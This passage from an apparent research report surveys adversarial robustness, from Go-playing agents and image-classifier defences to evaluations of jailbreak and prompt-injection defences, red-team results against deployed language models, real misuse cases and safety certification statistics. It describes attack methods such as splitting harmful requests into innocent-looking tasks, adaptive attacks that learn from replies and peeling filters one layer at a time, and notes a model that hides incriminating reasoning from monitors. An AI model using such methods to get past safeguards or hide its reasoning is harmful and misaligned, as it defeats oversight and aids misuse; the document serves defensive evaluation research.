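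Extra search also made attacks harder, but the effect was uneven. Increasing search from 4,096 to 10 million visits, a factor of about 2,400, reduced the original adversary's win rate only from 97% to 72%. Against the hardened version, eight times as much search cut the atari attack's win rate from 81% to 4%. Extra computation seems to help much more once training has weakened the underlying fault, and McDonald and colleagues found something similar for altered images.

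The Go experiments show that superhuman skill does not guarantee robustness. They are weaker evidence that general systems will stay vulnerable, because they tested only one family of training methods and the defenders could not adapt.

### Whether people are robust

Humans may be evidence that an intelligent system can be robust to adversarial inputs. Amateur Go players almost always defend successfully against the cyclic attack, and in a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people classified altered images more accurately than the best network did.

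Nearly all of this evidence comes from attacks designed against machines. Nobody can search for a person's weaknesses in the same way, because that would require copying the person's brain, freezing it, and playing a million games against it. Gleave suggests that people may also have adversarial examples, which are hard to find because experiments on people are expensive and nobody can compute how a brain will respond to each change in an image.

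There is some evidence that people are also vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Tseng and colleagues suspect that people are largely immune to small changes in natural images, but they treat the question as open and cite a 2023 paper by Veerabadran and colleagues, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. Influencing perception is a weaker effect than making someone mistake a bus for an ostrich, so networks could still be much more vulnerable than people. Gleave gives an example from outside the laboratory. Cult members have given up their possessions, their freedom and sometimes their lives, even though they were intelligent and humans evolved among others who tried to deceive them.

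People are therefore evidence that a system can avoid the particular mistakes networks make, but not that any system can withstand an attacker who has a perfect copy of it and unlimited time. Human institutions don't rely on having employees who can't be deceived. A bank limits what one deceived employee can do, much as the designs around an AI agent limit what a deceived model can do.

### When robustness might arrive

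Gleave also gave rough probabilities for when the problem will be solved, relative to the arrival of "transformative" AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape the economy:

| Adversarial robustness is solved | Gleave's probability, March 2023 |
|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% |
| After transformative AI | 45% |
| Never | 35% |

He uses "solved" to mean that nobody can in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. He would accept a system that attackers could always cheat out of 10% in a trade, or could divert for a while without lasting harm. This standard is much lower than robustness on every input, but he still put the chance that it would not be met before transformative AI at 80%.

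These are personal judgements made before the second set of Go experiments, and there is no formula linking them to the win rates. He expects a late solution mainly because the field had made limited progress in a decade. He also expects far more money to go into fixing vulnerable systems once much of the economy depends on them, and AI may do part of the research. Attackers will have better tools too, so he takes seriously the possibility that neither side ever gains a lasting advantage.

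He uses cryptography as his model for how defences might succeed after a long run of failures. Codebreakers defeated one cipher after another for centuries, and they broke the American standard of 1975 in 1999, largely because its keys were too short. Its successor, adopted in 2001, has withstood intense study. But cryptographers could state exactly what an attacker was allowed to do and what counted as a break, and they could design a cipher from scratch to meet that definition. Winning and losing are just as clearly defined in Go, but the player is a trained network that nobody designed move by move, and a general-purpose assistant doesn't even have a clear definition of failure.

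## Tests of published defences against adaptive attackers

KataGo's first defence stopped the attack it was built against, but the same adversary won again after further training. Most published defences for image classifiers and language models have failed in a similar way. Their developers report that known attacks fail, and other researchers later break the defence with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed or optimised against it.

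Known attacks are a weak test because people built them against earlier systems. A defence can block them by changing something they relied on, such as the wording of a prompt, and leave the underlying weakness in place. If the developer also trained the defence on those attacks, blocking them is even weaker evidence of robustness. An adaptive attacker studies the finished defence and looks for inputs that get past it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, note that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, while its developer has to show that no attack works.

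### Gradient masking

White-box attacks on image classifiers usually use the gradient, or slope, of the loss to increase the loss in small steps. A defence masks its gradient when these steps no longer lead to adversarial examples even though such examples still exist.

Rounding alone can cause this. Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by giving each a score, and the correct class is 200 points ahead. The probability it assigns to that class is

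$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-200}},$$

and the gradient of the usual loss is proportional to $1-p$, which is about $10^{-87}$. The arithmetic that most neural networks use rounds a number that small to zero, so the attack never moves and the classifier looks perfectly robust. If a tester divides both scores by 100, the classifier gives exactly the same answers as before, but $1-p$ is now 0.12 and the attack has a gradient to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, rescaled a published CIFAR-10 network in this way. Its gradient had been zero almost everywhere, and the rescaling was enough to give a much more accurate measure of its robustness.

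Athalye and colleagues looked for masking in nine defences accepted in 2018 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand an attacker with full access, but none came with a proof. Seven masked their gradients. Some included a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding pixel values. Others changed each picture at random, so a gradient computed for one random change was wrong for the next, or put the picture through so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues got round all of these obstacles, for example by averaging the gradient over many random changes, and defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

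One of these defences randomly resized and padded each picture. Its developers had dismissed an attack that accounted for more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. Another team had combined its defence with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. A better attack reduced this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved by itself. The team had trained the network against an attack too weak to expose its real mistakes, so training did not correct them.

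The two defences that did not mask their gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute their claims. They also listed five signs of masking:

- An attack that takes one large step does better than one that takes many small steps.
- An attacker without the weights does better than one who has them.
- Attacks sometimes fail even with no limit on how much the picture may change.
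- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient finds none.
- Raising the limit on changes does not raise the success rate.

More information or freedom should never make an attacker worse off, so each of these signs suggests that the search is failing. Nicholas Carlini, who worked on several of these re-tests, describes a blatant case in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A defence published at a leading computer-security conference was 92% accurate on ordinary pictures, and its developers' own attack raised accuracy to 100% on a sample. Carlini reversed the attack's direction by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

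Researchers then began to treat the absence of all five signs of gradient masking as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs do not cover every case, as Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned.

### Adaptive tests that were too weak

In 2017 hardly any developers tested their defences against adaptive attacks, but by 2020 nearly all of them did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested whether the newer defences were therefore robust. They chose thirteen from three leading conferences for their variety of ideas and reported the results for every one. Their attacks defeated all thirteen, and most of the defences added no robustness at all.

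The attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Developers had often reused an attack built for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. In other cases, their attack maximised a quantity that did not correspond to success, so even a perfect search could have missed the adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues contacted every team. One did not reply, and the rest agreed that the attacks worked. No single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

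*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* set out good practice for testing defences, but a year later Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow it could produce faulty evaluations.

### Standard test suites

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to automate much of the testing. It runs four attacks in turn, including one that does not use the gradient, and needs no tuning for each new defence. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found lower accuracy than the paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers the drop was more than 10 percentage points. They offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

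*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack that soon held more than 120 evaluations. It excludes classifiers that have no usable gradient, behave randomly or run an optimisation for each input, because AutoAttack is unreliable on them. The software gives a warning when its gradient-free attack finds noticeably more errors than the others, which is one of the five signs of masking. One network that triggered the warning had a published accuracy of 52.4% under attack, but AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5% and a simple adaptive attack reduced it to 7.4%.

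The leaderboard gave researchers a common measure, and *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes it as the most widely used of its kind. The best entries were all variants of adversarial training, improved with extra data and better training methods. The rules excluded some other designs, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the results.

The defence Ensemble Everything Everywhere adds random noise to copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines the predictions from different layers of the network. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that it was 62% accurate on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 54% accurate under a longer gradient search. When they adapted the attack to the defence's randomness and its unusual way of combining predictions, accuracy fell to 11%.

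Two existing checks would have exposed the masking. The first plots the loss around a picture, and here the plot showed many spikes where a gradient search would get stuck. The second plants a known flaw, much as SoundnessBench does for verifiers. The tester retrains the network's last layer so that every picture has an adversarial example nearby, then runs the original attack. The attack found such an example only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to show that the real network was robust.

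Attackers also make mistakes. In the first version of their report, Zhang and colleagues changed pictures by up to ten times the permitted amount because of a bug. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the error, and Zhang's group corrected the results. The group now recommends saving the altered pictures and checking them with a separate program. A successful attack that can be checked this way is unusually strong evidence, because anyone can confirm that the picture is within the limit and that the classifier gets it wrong.

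### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities tested twelve language-model defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Most of the developers had reported near-zero attack success rates, usually after testing against a fixed collection of old attacks or an automated attack that used little computation. Nasr and colleagues adapted automated searches to each defence and checked the successful attacks by hand.

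| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Filters that flag suspicious text | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| Hidden checks that the attacker is not supposed to know about | 2 | 95% for one; the other also failed, on a different measure |

The rates come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the defences, but they still differ greatly from the original results. One model trained to resist prompt injection let through 2% of a standard set of attacks but 96% of the adapted ones. Nasr and colleagues compare this result with early adversarial training for images, which failed when training used a fixed set of attacks and began to work when developers searched for new ones throughout training.

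The researchers also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded in every case. We can infer little from this about what one person could do, but it does show that automated testing of language models misses attacks that people can find. With image classifiers, by contrast, simple programs find adversarial examples far better than people do.

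### Attackers that learn from replies

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much an attacker gains from seeing how a model responds. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked and defended in 21 scenarios, such as keeping a password secret or judging a research paper while ignoring forged reviews. Each of the 945 contests lasted up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembered earlier rounds, but the defender started each round in a new conversation.

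Attacks succeeded in 0% to 1% of contests when only the first round was counted. Over 15 rounds, they succeeded in 7.9% of contests against Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates were still rising when the contests ended. The abstract in the conference programme gives a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%.

An attacker with 15 attempts would probably do better than one with a single attempt even without learning anything. To separate the effect of learning from that of extra attempts, Jain and colleagues ran a further test on three scenarios. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while one with the same number of attempts but no memory won none, which is good evidence of learning. The size of the overall increase is less informative, because the designers had revised the scenarios so that attacks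 could emerge over several rounds.

They also saved and replayed the inputs from 62 successful contests. The inputs worked 67% of the time against the original target model, but only 12% of the time against the other two. A developer who tested a new model only on attacks collected from other models would therefore have missed most of these weaknesses.

An average rate across attacks can also hide a serious weakness to one of them. In a larger follow-up, Claude Opus 4.6 leaked the password in 30 of 60 contests and never accepted the forged reviews, while Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked the password three times and accepted the forgeries 26 times. In another test, no forgeries succeeded after the models were given a paragraph telling them to trust the original task over later additions, but the password leaked in 18 of 45 contests both with and without that paragraph.

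### What an unbroken defence shows

A successful attack refutes a specific claim about a specific defence without proving that the underlying idea is worthless. Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the thirteen techniques might help in another form. A failed attack shows only that the effort spent was not enough to break the defence. Ensemble Everything Everywhere, for example, would have counted as unbroken if testing had stopped at AutoAttack.

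Failed attacks still provide stronger evidence of robustness as they accumulate. Few defences have been tested as heavily as Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. AutoAttack lowered its measured accuracy by less than two percentage points, and by the time of *RobustBench* its accuracy under the two best attacks differed by only 0.03 points. When many different attacks give such similar results, a much better one is unlikely, though still possible.

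One objection to these tests is that real attackers rarely have a model's weights. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examines whether nine defences that fail against attackers with full access could still work against weaker ones. Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows the design, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails as soon as the secret gets out. Nasr and colleagues also had considerable success with less access. They defeated one of the hidden checks 76% of the time without using knowledge of how it worked, and the people in their contest had only limited information. However, their automated attacks on filters used the filter's confidence score, which a commercial service can withhold.

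The attackers' budgets are open to a similar objection. Athalye and colleagues answer that a defence is no more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues likewise set out to learn whether each defence works regardless of the attacker's effort, and they would not call a defence secure if a cluster of processors could defeat it in a day. This is the right standard for a safety guarantee, since one determined attacker may be enough to cause a disaster. A company trying to reduce everyday misuse has good reason to care how much effort an attack takes, which these experiments were not designed to measure.

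The more serious objection is that companies combine several defences, while researchers mostly test them one at a time. Nasr and colleagues did test one commercial filter, Google's Model Armor, in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. They also report getting past several filters at once. Layers help less when an attacker can keep trying. If three filters each stop 90% of attempts and their errors are independent, one attempt in a thousand gets through, but an attacker who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. Filters trained on similar data will also tend to miss the same attempts.

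By the same calculation, a layer that closes an account after ten blocked attempts could make a real difference, because the attacker would need about 300 accounts. None of the twelve defences included a measure of this kind. Jain and colleagues found a comparable effect in three scenarios, where letting the defender remember earlier rounds cut the attacker's success rate from 57% to 31%. The published tests therefore refute the claims made for individual defences, but only tests of deployed systems can measure how well a company can protect a complete service.

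### Carlini's assessment

Carlini says in his talk that the image research has produced more than 9,000 papers in ten years but very limited progress. He expects critics to say he picked the worst papers, so he also looks at the best ones. When AutoAttack appeared in 2020, accuracy on CIFAR-10 seemed to be climbing steadily towards about 90%, but he says it then levelled off.

Accuracy under AutoAttack rose by about 22 points between 2017 and October 2020 and by only 8 more by 2024. Progress slowed sharply, but "levelled off" is a little too strong. Carlini also allows that the field may have made the problem too hard by giving the attacker complete access and control over every pixel. Still, any five-year-old can do this task, and he advises people working on AI safety to choose problems that do not require solving adversarial examples first.

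Carlini thinks language models could be easier to defend than image classifiers in one respect, because a prompt might contain a thousand words, while a picture can have a million values that an attacker can adjust continuously. But he expects it to be much harder to find out whether a defence has worked. He says he can tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier is any good, and he doubts that anyone can do this for a language model.

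## Red-team results for deployed language models

Red-teamers, who attack a system so that its developer can fix the faults they find, have tested several finished products that combine many defences. Their results are the best argument for relying on tested defences instead of proofs.

### Safeguards in layers

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the defences around a family of models whose largest member is GPT-5.6 Sol. The first is training the model to refuse. On OpenAI's test of severe biological requests, Sol responded safely 94.3% of the time, compared with 95.8% for its predecessor, but it refused only 1.1% of harmless biology questions, down from 8.3%.

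Other models monitor the conversation. A fast classifier passes messages about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity to a slower reasoning model, which checks them against a list of threats and can block the answer. For Sol, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activations as it generates text. If the activations suggest a harmful answer, the system pauses the text until a separate check is complete. Ball and colleagues' theorem about fast filters does not cover these classifiers, because they can use computation that the model has already done.

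On a deliberately difficult test set, OpenAI's monitoring caught 94.8% of high-risk biological cases but only 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases. OpenAI also reviews accounts that keep triggering the monitors and can restrict or ban them. When someone reports a jailbreak, its staff reproduce it, change the defences and test again.

Layered safeguards help most against harm that takes many steps. OpenAI expects a serious cyberattack to need dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If a jailbreak has a 95% chance of getting each exchange past the safeguards, independently of the others, the chance of completing 100 exchanges without a block is $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%. At 99.9% per exchange, that chance rises to 90%, which is why OpenAI worries mainly about universal jailbreaks. The safeguards are much less effective against harm that needs only one answer, though OpenAI expects that someone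 making a biological weapon would also have to return repeatedly for help.

OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks and tried the best one on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, against 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the attack hardly reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attacker solved 10.0%. After OpenAI added further defences, the figure fell to zero, but that result covers only this one attack, which the company had just used to improve the defences.

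### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's version of this approach has the longest public record. Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. A language model used it to write a large number of permitted and forbidden examples, and the team rephrased many of them in the style of known jailbreaks. They trained one classifier on prompts and another on answers. The answer classifier scores each answer as the model writes it and can stop the model partway through.

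Red-teamers spent 3,000 hours testing a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but it refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power for ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak attempts. The success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. With the classifiers, the model refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and took 23.7% more computation to run.

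In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a model with these classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Within about a week, four of the 339 participants had succeeded on all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The practical version was less cautious than the prototype, so the two tests are not strictly comparable. Still, thousands of hours of testing without a universal jailbreak poorly predicted what new attackers would find in days.

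Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). Attackers had got past the first version by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces or by having the model disguise its answer, so the new classifier reads each answer together with the preceding conversation. A check on the model's activations screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. This takes about a fortieth of the computation needed to run the larger classifier on everything, and the system refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The team reported that more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming produced no universal jailbreak.

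False refusals and the computing power that such filters need both fell a long way in a year, so there is much less reason to leave the filters out. It is less clear how secure they are. In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that it says generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### The same attacks on four products

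Developers test their own models in different ways, so their figures are hard to compare. FAR.AI, the research nonprofit that Gleave runs, tried one set of attacks on the leading models of four companies. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three of these can carry a harmful request by themselves, for example inside a fictional document. The others disguise or strengthen the request, or follow it with a scripted second message.

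The techniques combine in more than 100 million ways. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. They tested these on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Each combination had to work on at least half of a small sample of requests in a domain, and then on half of a larger sample, before they tested it on all 72 requests. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one or more domains.

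| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations were universal against Grok 4.5, although the expert had not tailored them to any model. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok at $24 for cyber requests alone. All these estimates are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for ranking the models than as prices. Timm and colleagues also tried other estimation methods, which changed the amounts but not the ranking.

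The counts of successful jailbreaks are probably too low. A language model graded the replies, and in a check against 600 human judgements it missed about 24% of real successes and counted about 2% of failures as successes. If those rates held throughout, a jailbreak that scored 75% would actually have worked on about 98% of requests. However, the graders checked whether a reply was specific and relevant, not whether it was correct, so some replies counted as successes may not contain working instructions.

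If 1,000 random combinations all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such combinations work. But 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so there could still be many universal jailbreaks made only from techniques on FAR.AI's list. The $14,200 figure is likewise a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding one, if one exists. FAR.AI says in its announcement that the result is "not a certificate of safety".

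### Why GPT-5.6 Sol both held and failed

OpenAI also gave AISI access to GPT-5.6 Sol for several rounds of testing. According to OpenAI, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours. Some kept working throughout long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing exploits for them, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak before launch, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

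AISI's result is compatible with FAR.AI's because the two groups attacked in different ways. Timm and colleagues fixed every attack in advance. They excluded adaptive methods, which adjust an attack according to how the target responds, because of the cost of running them on so many requests. These methods include Boundary Point Jailbreaking, and the team acknowledges that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. AISI's experts could revise their attacks as they went. They also knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, read the reasoning of the model that judged each exchange, and saw the classifiers' verdicts in real time. An ordinary attacker sees only an answer or a refusal, and risks losing their account.

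FAR.AI also tested Sol later, in the week of July 13, after OpenAI had responded to AISI's findings, so some of the weaknesses may have been gone by then. FAR.AI sent its requests through a chat interface, while some of AISI's jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model used tools.

FAR.AI's test shows that a person who recombines known tricks probably won't break Sol with little effort. AISI's shows that skilled people with inside information could break versions of Sol in hours. A capable attacker without that information would probably need longer, but neither test measured how much longer. AISI's result matters more for a safety guarantee, because the guarantee should not depend on keeping that information secret.

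Layers can also help an attacker who learns which one blocked an attempt. McKenzie and colleagues used their STACK attack, which Timm and colleagues cite, to defeat a series of filters one at a time. They succeeded on 71% of requests about catastrophic harm, where conventional attacks had succeeded on none. A developer can make this harder by giving the same refusal whichever layer blocked the request, though differences in timing may still reveal which one it was.

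### Expert time and company effort

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that AISI's experts had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested. For two leading systems released six months apart, they needed ten minutes and a publicly known method to jailbreak the first, but more than seven hours and a new method for the second. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports on a later test of Sol's predecessor.

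| System | Type of request | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system in AISI's comparison | Biological | 10 minutes |
| System released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours |

The roughly fortyfold rise between the first two rows is the clearest evidence that safeguards can make attacks much harder. The 2026 rows do not continue the rise, but they can't show whether protection has stopped improving, because they concern a different kind of request and the testers of GPT-5.6 Sol had unusually good access. All the times are for professional experts, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

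AISI found little sign that more capable models are harder to fool. It compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to human attackers in a public contest. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$). FAR.AI's results are consistent with this. After Grok 4.5 replaced Grok 4.3, the expert's combinations no longer produced universal jailbreaks for biological requests, but Timm and colleagues found at least as many as before in every other domain.

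AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort a company puts into building and testing its defences. The best evidence comes from comparisons within a single model, where size and general ability are the same. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse, where companies had worked hardest, and about ten minutes for other categories. Part of the gap may exist because dangerous biological requests have fewer innocent uses than, say, questions about network security, so a filter can block them with less inconvenience to other users.

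A model's ability can even help an attacker, who, AISI points out, might talk to it in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. This is a practical version of the gap in computing power that Ball and colleagues exploited with time-lock puzzles. In the experiments on model size, adversarial training also improved robustness more than size alone did, so the evidence from research models agrees with the evidence from products.

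OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it significantly more robust to jailbreaks than Sol, including over longer tasks, based on internal and external testing. The overview gives no success rates or expert hours, so it supports a claim of improvement but not an estimate of its size. When OpenAI studied whether the model could hide its own misbehaviour, it also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. If the same happens when a user misleads the model, monitors that read its reasoning will catch less.

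### Misuse outside the laboratory

Attackers have already got past safeguards in real operations. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reports that a group used its programming agent to target about thirty organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers split the work into tasks that each looked innocent and told the model that it was doing defensive security testing. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic noticed the activity in September 2025, investigated it and banned the accounts.

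Here the model's refusals failed, and account monitoring worked only after some of the damage was done. That is a reasonable result for a layer meant to limit repeated misuse, but it would be a poor one if a single success could kill thousands of people.

Less organised groups also learn these methods. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast page about FAR.AI's work, describes how cells of the terrorist group Boko Haram taught one another to jailbreak the models they used, including for help with explosives. Such cases show that attackers jailbreak models, but not how often safeguards stop them, because nobody can count the people who gave up after a refusal or the successes that no company noticed.

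### What a price of attack can support

A company can use red-team results to argue that its model has become harder to attack. If the best known jailbreak used to take an expert ten minutes and the best one now takes seven hours, fewer people will manage it, and monitors have more time to notice them. Frequent patching makes attacks harder still, as it did in the Go experiments, because attackers have to find a new method when the old one stops working. But a company can patch only the jailbreaks it knows about, such as those red-teamers report, and criminals have every reason to keep theirs secret.

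Red-teaming puts no upper limit on the chance of failure, even when nobody on the team succeeds. To turn the seven hours of expert work needed to break a model into a probability of disaster, a developer would need to know how many capable people will try, how long they will persist and whether any of them has a better method than the red team. The effort required can also fall suddenly. One person may spend weeks on a universal jailbreak, after which anyone who obtains it can use it easily until the company finds out.

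Society's protection also depends on the model with the weakest safeguards that an attacker can use. If Claude Fable 5 refuses a request, the attacker can try Grok 4.5, or download an open-weight model and run it without filters. Basic techniques easily remove such a model's trained refusals, and its developer cannot patch copies others already have. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to write many of the harmful requests for their tests.

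AISI expects a given capability to become cheaper to build over time, making it increasingly hard to ensure that every model with that capability has safeguards. It still sees value in protecting the most advanced models, because this delays when dangerous capabilities become cheap and widely available. Governments and companies can use the delay to prepare, for instance by fixing vulnerable software before attackers have equally good tools for finding its flaws.

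## Statistical testing and certification in safety-critical industries

A company learns from a red team how much work one attack took, but engineers who certify aircraft, cars and medical devices usually need to know how often a system will fail. A short calculation gives the amount of testing needed to estimate that rate.

### How much testing a low failure rate needs

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-np}$. A tester who sees no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, every value of $p$ for which that chance is below 5%. Since $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05, this leaves

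$$p \le \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Testing needed without a single failure |
|---|---|
| At most one failure in 1,000 decisions | 3,000 decisions |
| No more road injuries than US drivers cause | 3.9 million miles |
| No more road deaths than US drivers cause | 275 million miles |
| At most one failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |

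The road figures use accident rates from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven. A hundred self-driving cars, driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death by the end of 2015. By the rule of three, that record showed only that the fleet's death rate was less than about 210 times the human rate.

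Even a car twice as safe as the average driver would probably fail this test. A car exactly as safe as the average driver would be expected to have three fatal accidents in 275 million miles, so it has a 5% chance of finishing with none. The chance is 22% for a car twice as safe and 74% for one ten times as safe. If the developer instead accepts that some deaths will occur and wants to measure the fatality rate to within 20%, the test requires 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

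RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concludes that it may be impossible to gauge the safety of these cars until a great many are on the road. Releasing them early might save more lives overall, because they could improve faster, but a backlash after a crash could stop the industry.

Aviation has the same problem with a stricter target. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli consider a flight-control system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would average 10 billion hours between failures, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years, on average, to see the first one.

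NASA researchers Butler and Finelli also examined three ways to shorten the wait. One is to repair each fault that testers find and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight-control target after 23 repairs, but the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to appear, because testing finds the frequent faults early and leaves the rare ones. Companies that patch jailbreaks as users report them face a similar problem, except that attackers don't wait for a rare fault to turn up by chance.

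The benefit of redundancy depends on whether the programs fail independently. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and fail independently, they fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Testers could establish each program's rate with 300,000 hours of testing, but confirming independence at that level would take as much testing as measuring the combined system's failure rate directly. Independence is especially doubtful for learned systems, because one adversarial example often fools several networks.

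The remaining possibility is to test faster than real time. If a system acts once a day and testers can run each action in a tenth of a second, reaching the same target takes only 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli point out that a flight-control system acts at least ten times a second, which removes the advantage. Simulation can also speed up the testing of learned systems, but the simulated inputs have to resemble the real ones, and testers have to know the correct output for each.

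All these calculations assume that neither the system nor its use changes. The researcher Lorenzo Strigini accepts the RAND conclusion and states this assumption in a post to a system safety mailing list, which Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. A car company that replaces its driving network every few months cannot simply add up the miles from all the versions. It also needs an argument that the new network is at least as safe as the old one.

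### What an attacker does to the calculation

The rule of three bounds the failure rate on inputs like those in the test. Let $p$ be that rate, let $a$ be the share of inputs that come from an attacker, and let $s$ be the share of those that succeed. The system's overall failure rate is then

$$(1-a)\,p + a\,s.$$

Suppose testers have somehow shown that $p$, the failure rate on ordinary inputs, is one in a billion. If one input in ten million comes from an attacker and half of those cause a failure, the overall failure rate is about 51 in a billion. Further testing on ordinary inputs can reduce only the one in a billion that comes from ordinary failures, which is already negligible.

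*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about how the two professions think. Safety engineers can often estimate the rate of accidents from past data because the causes stay fairly stable, while security engineers prefer to reason about the worst case. Qi and colleagues add that a safeguard which fails under attack may still prevent a lot of accidental harm. That is a fair defence of such safeguards, but it applies to $p$, not $s$.

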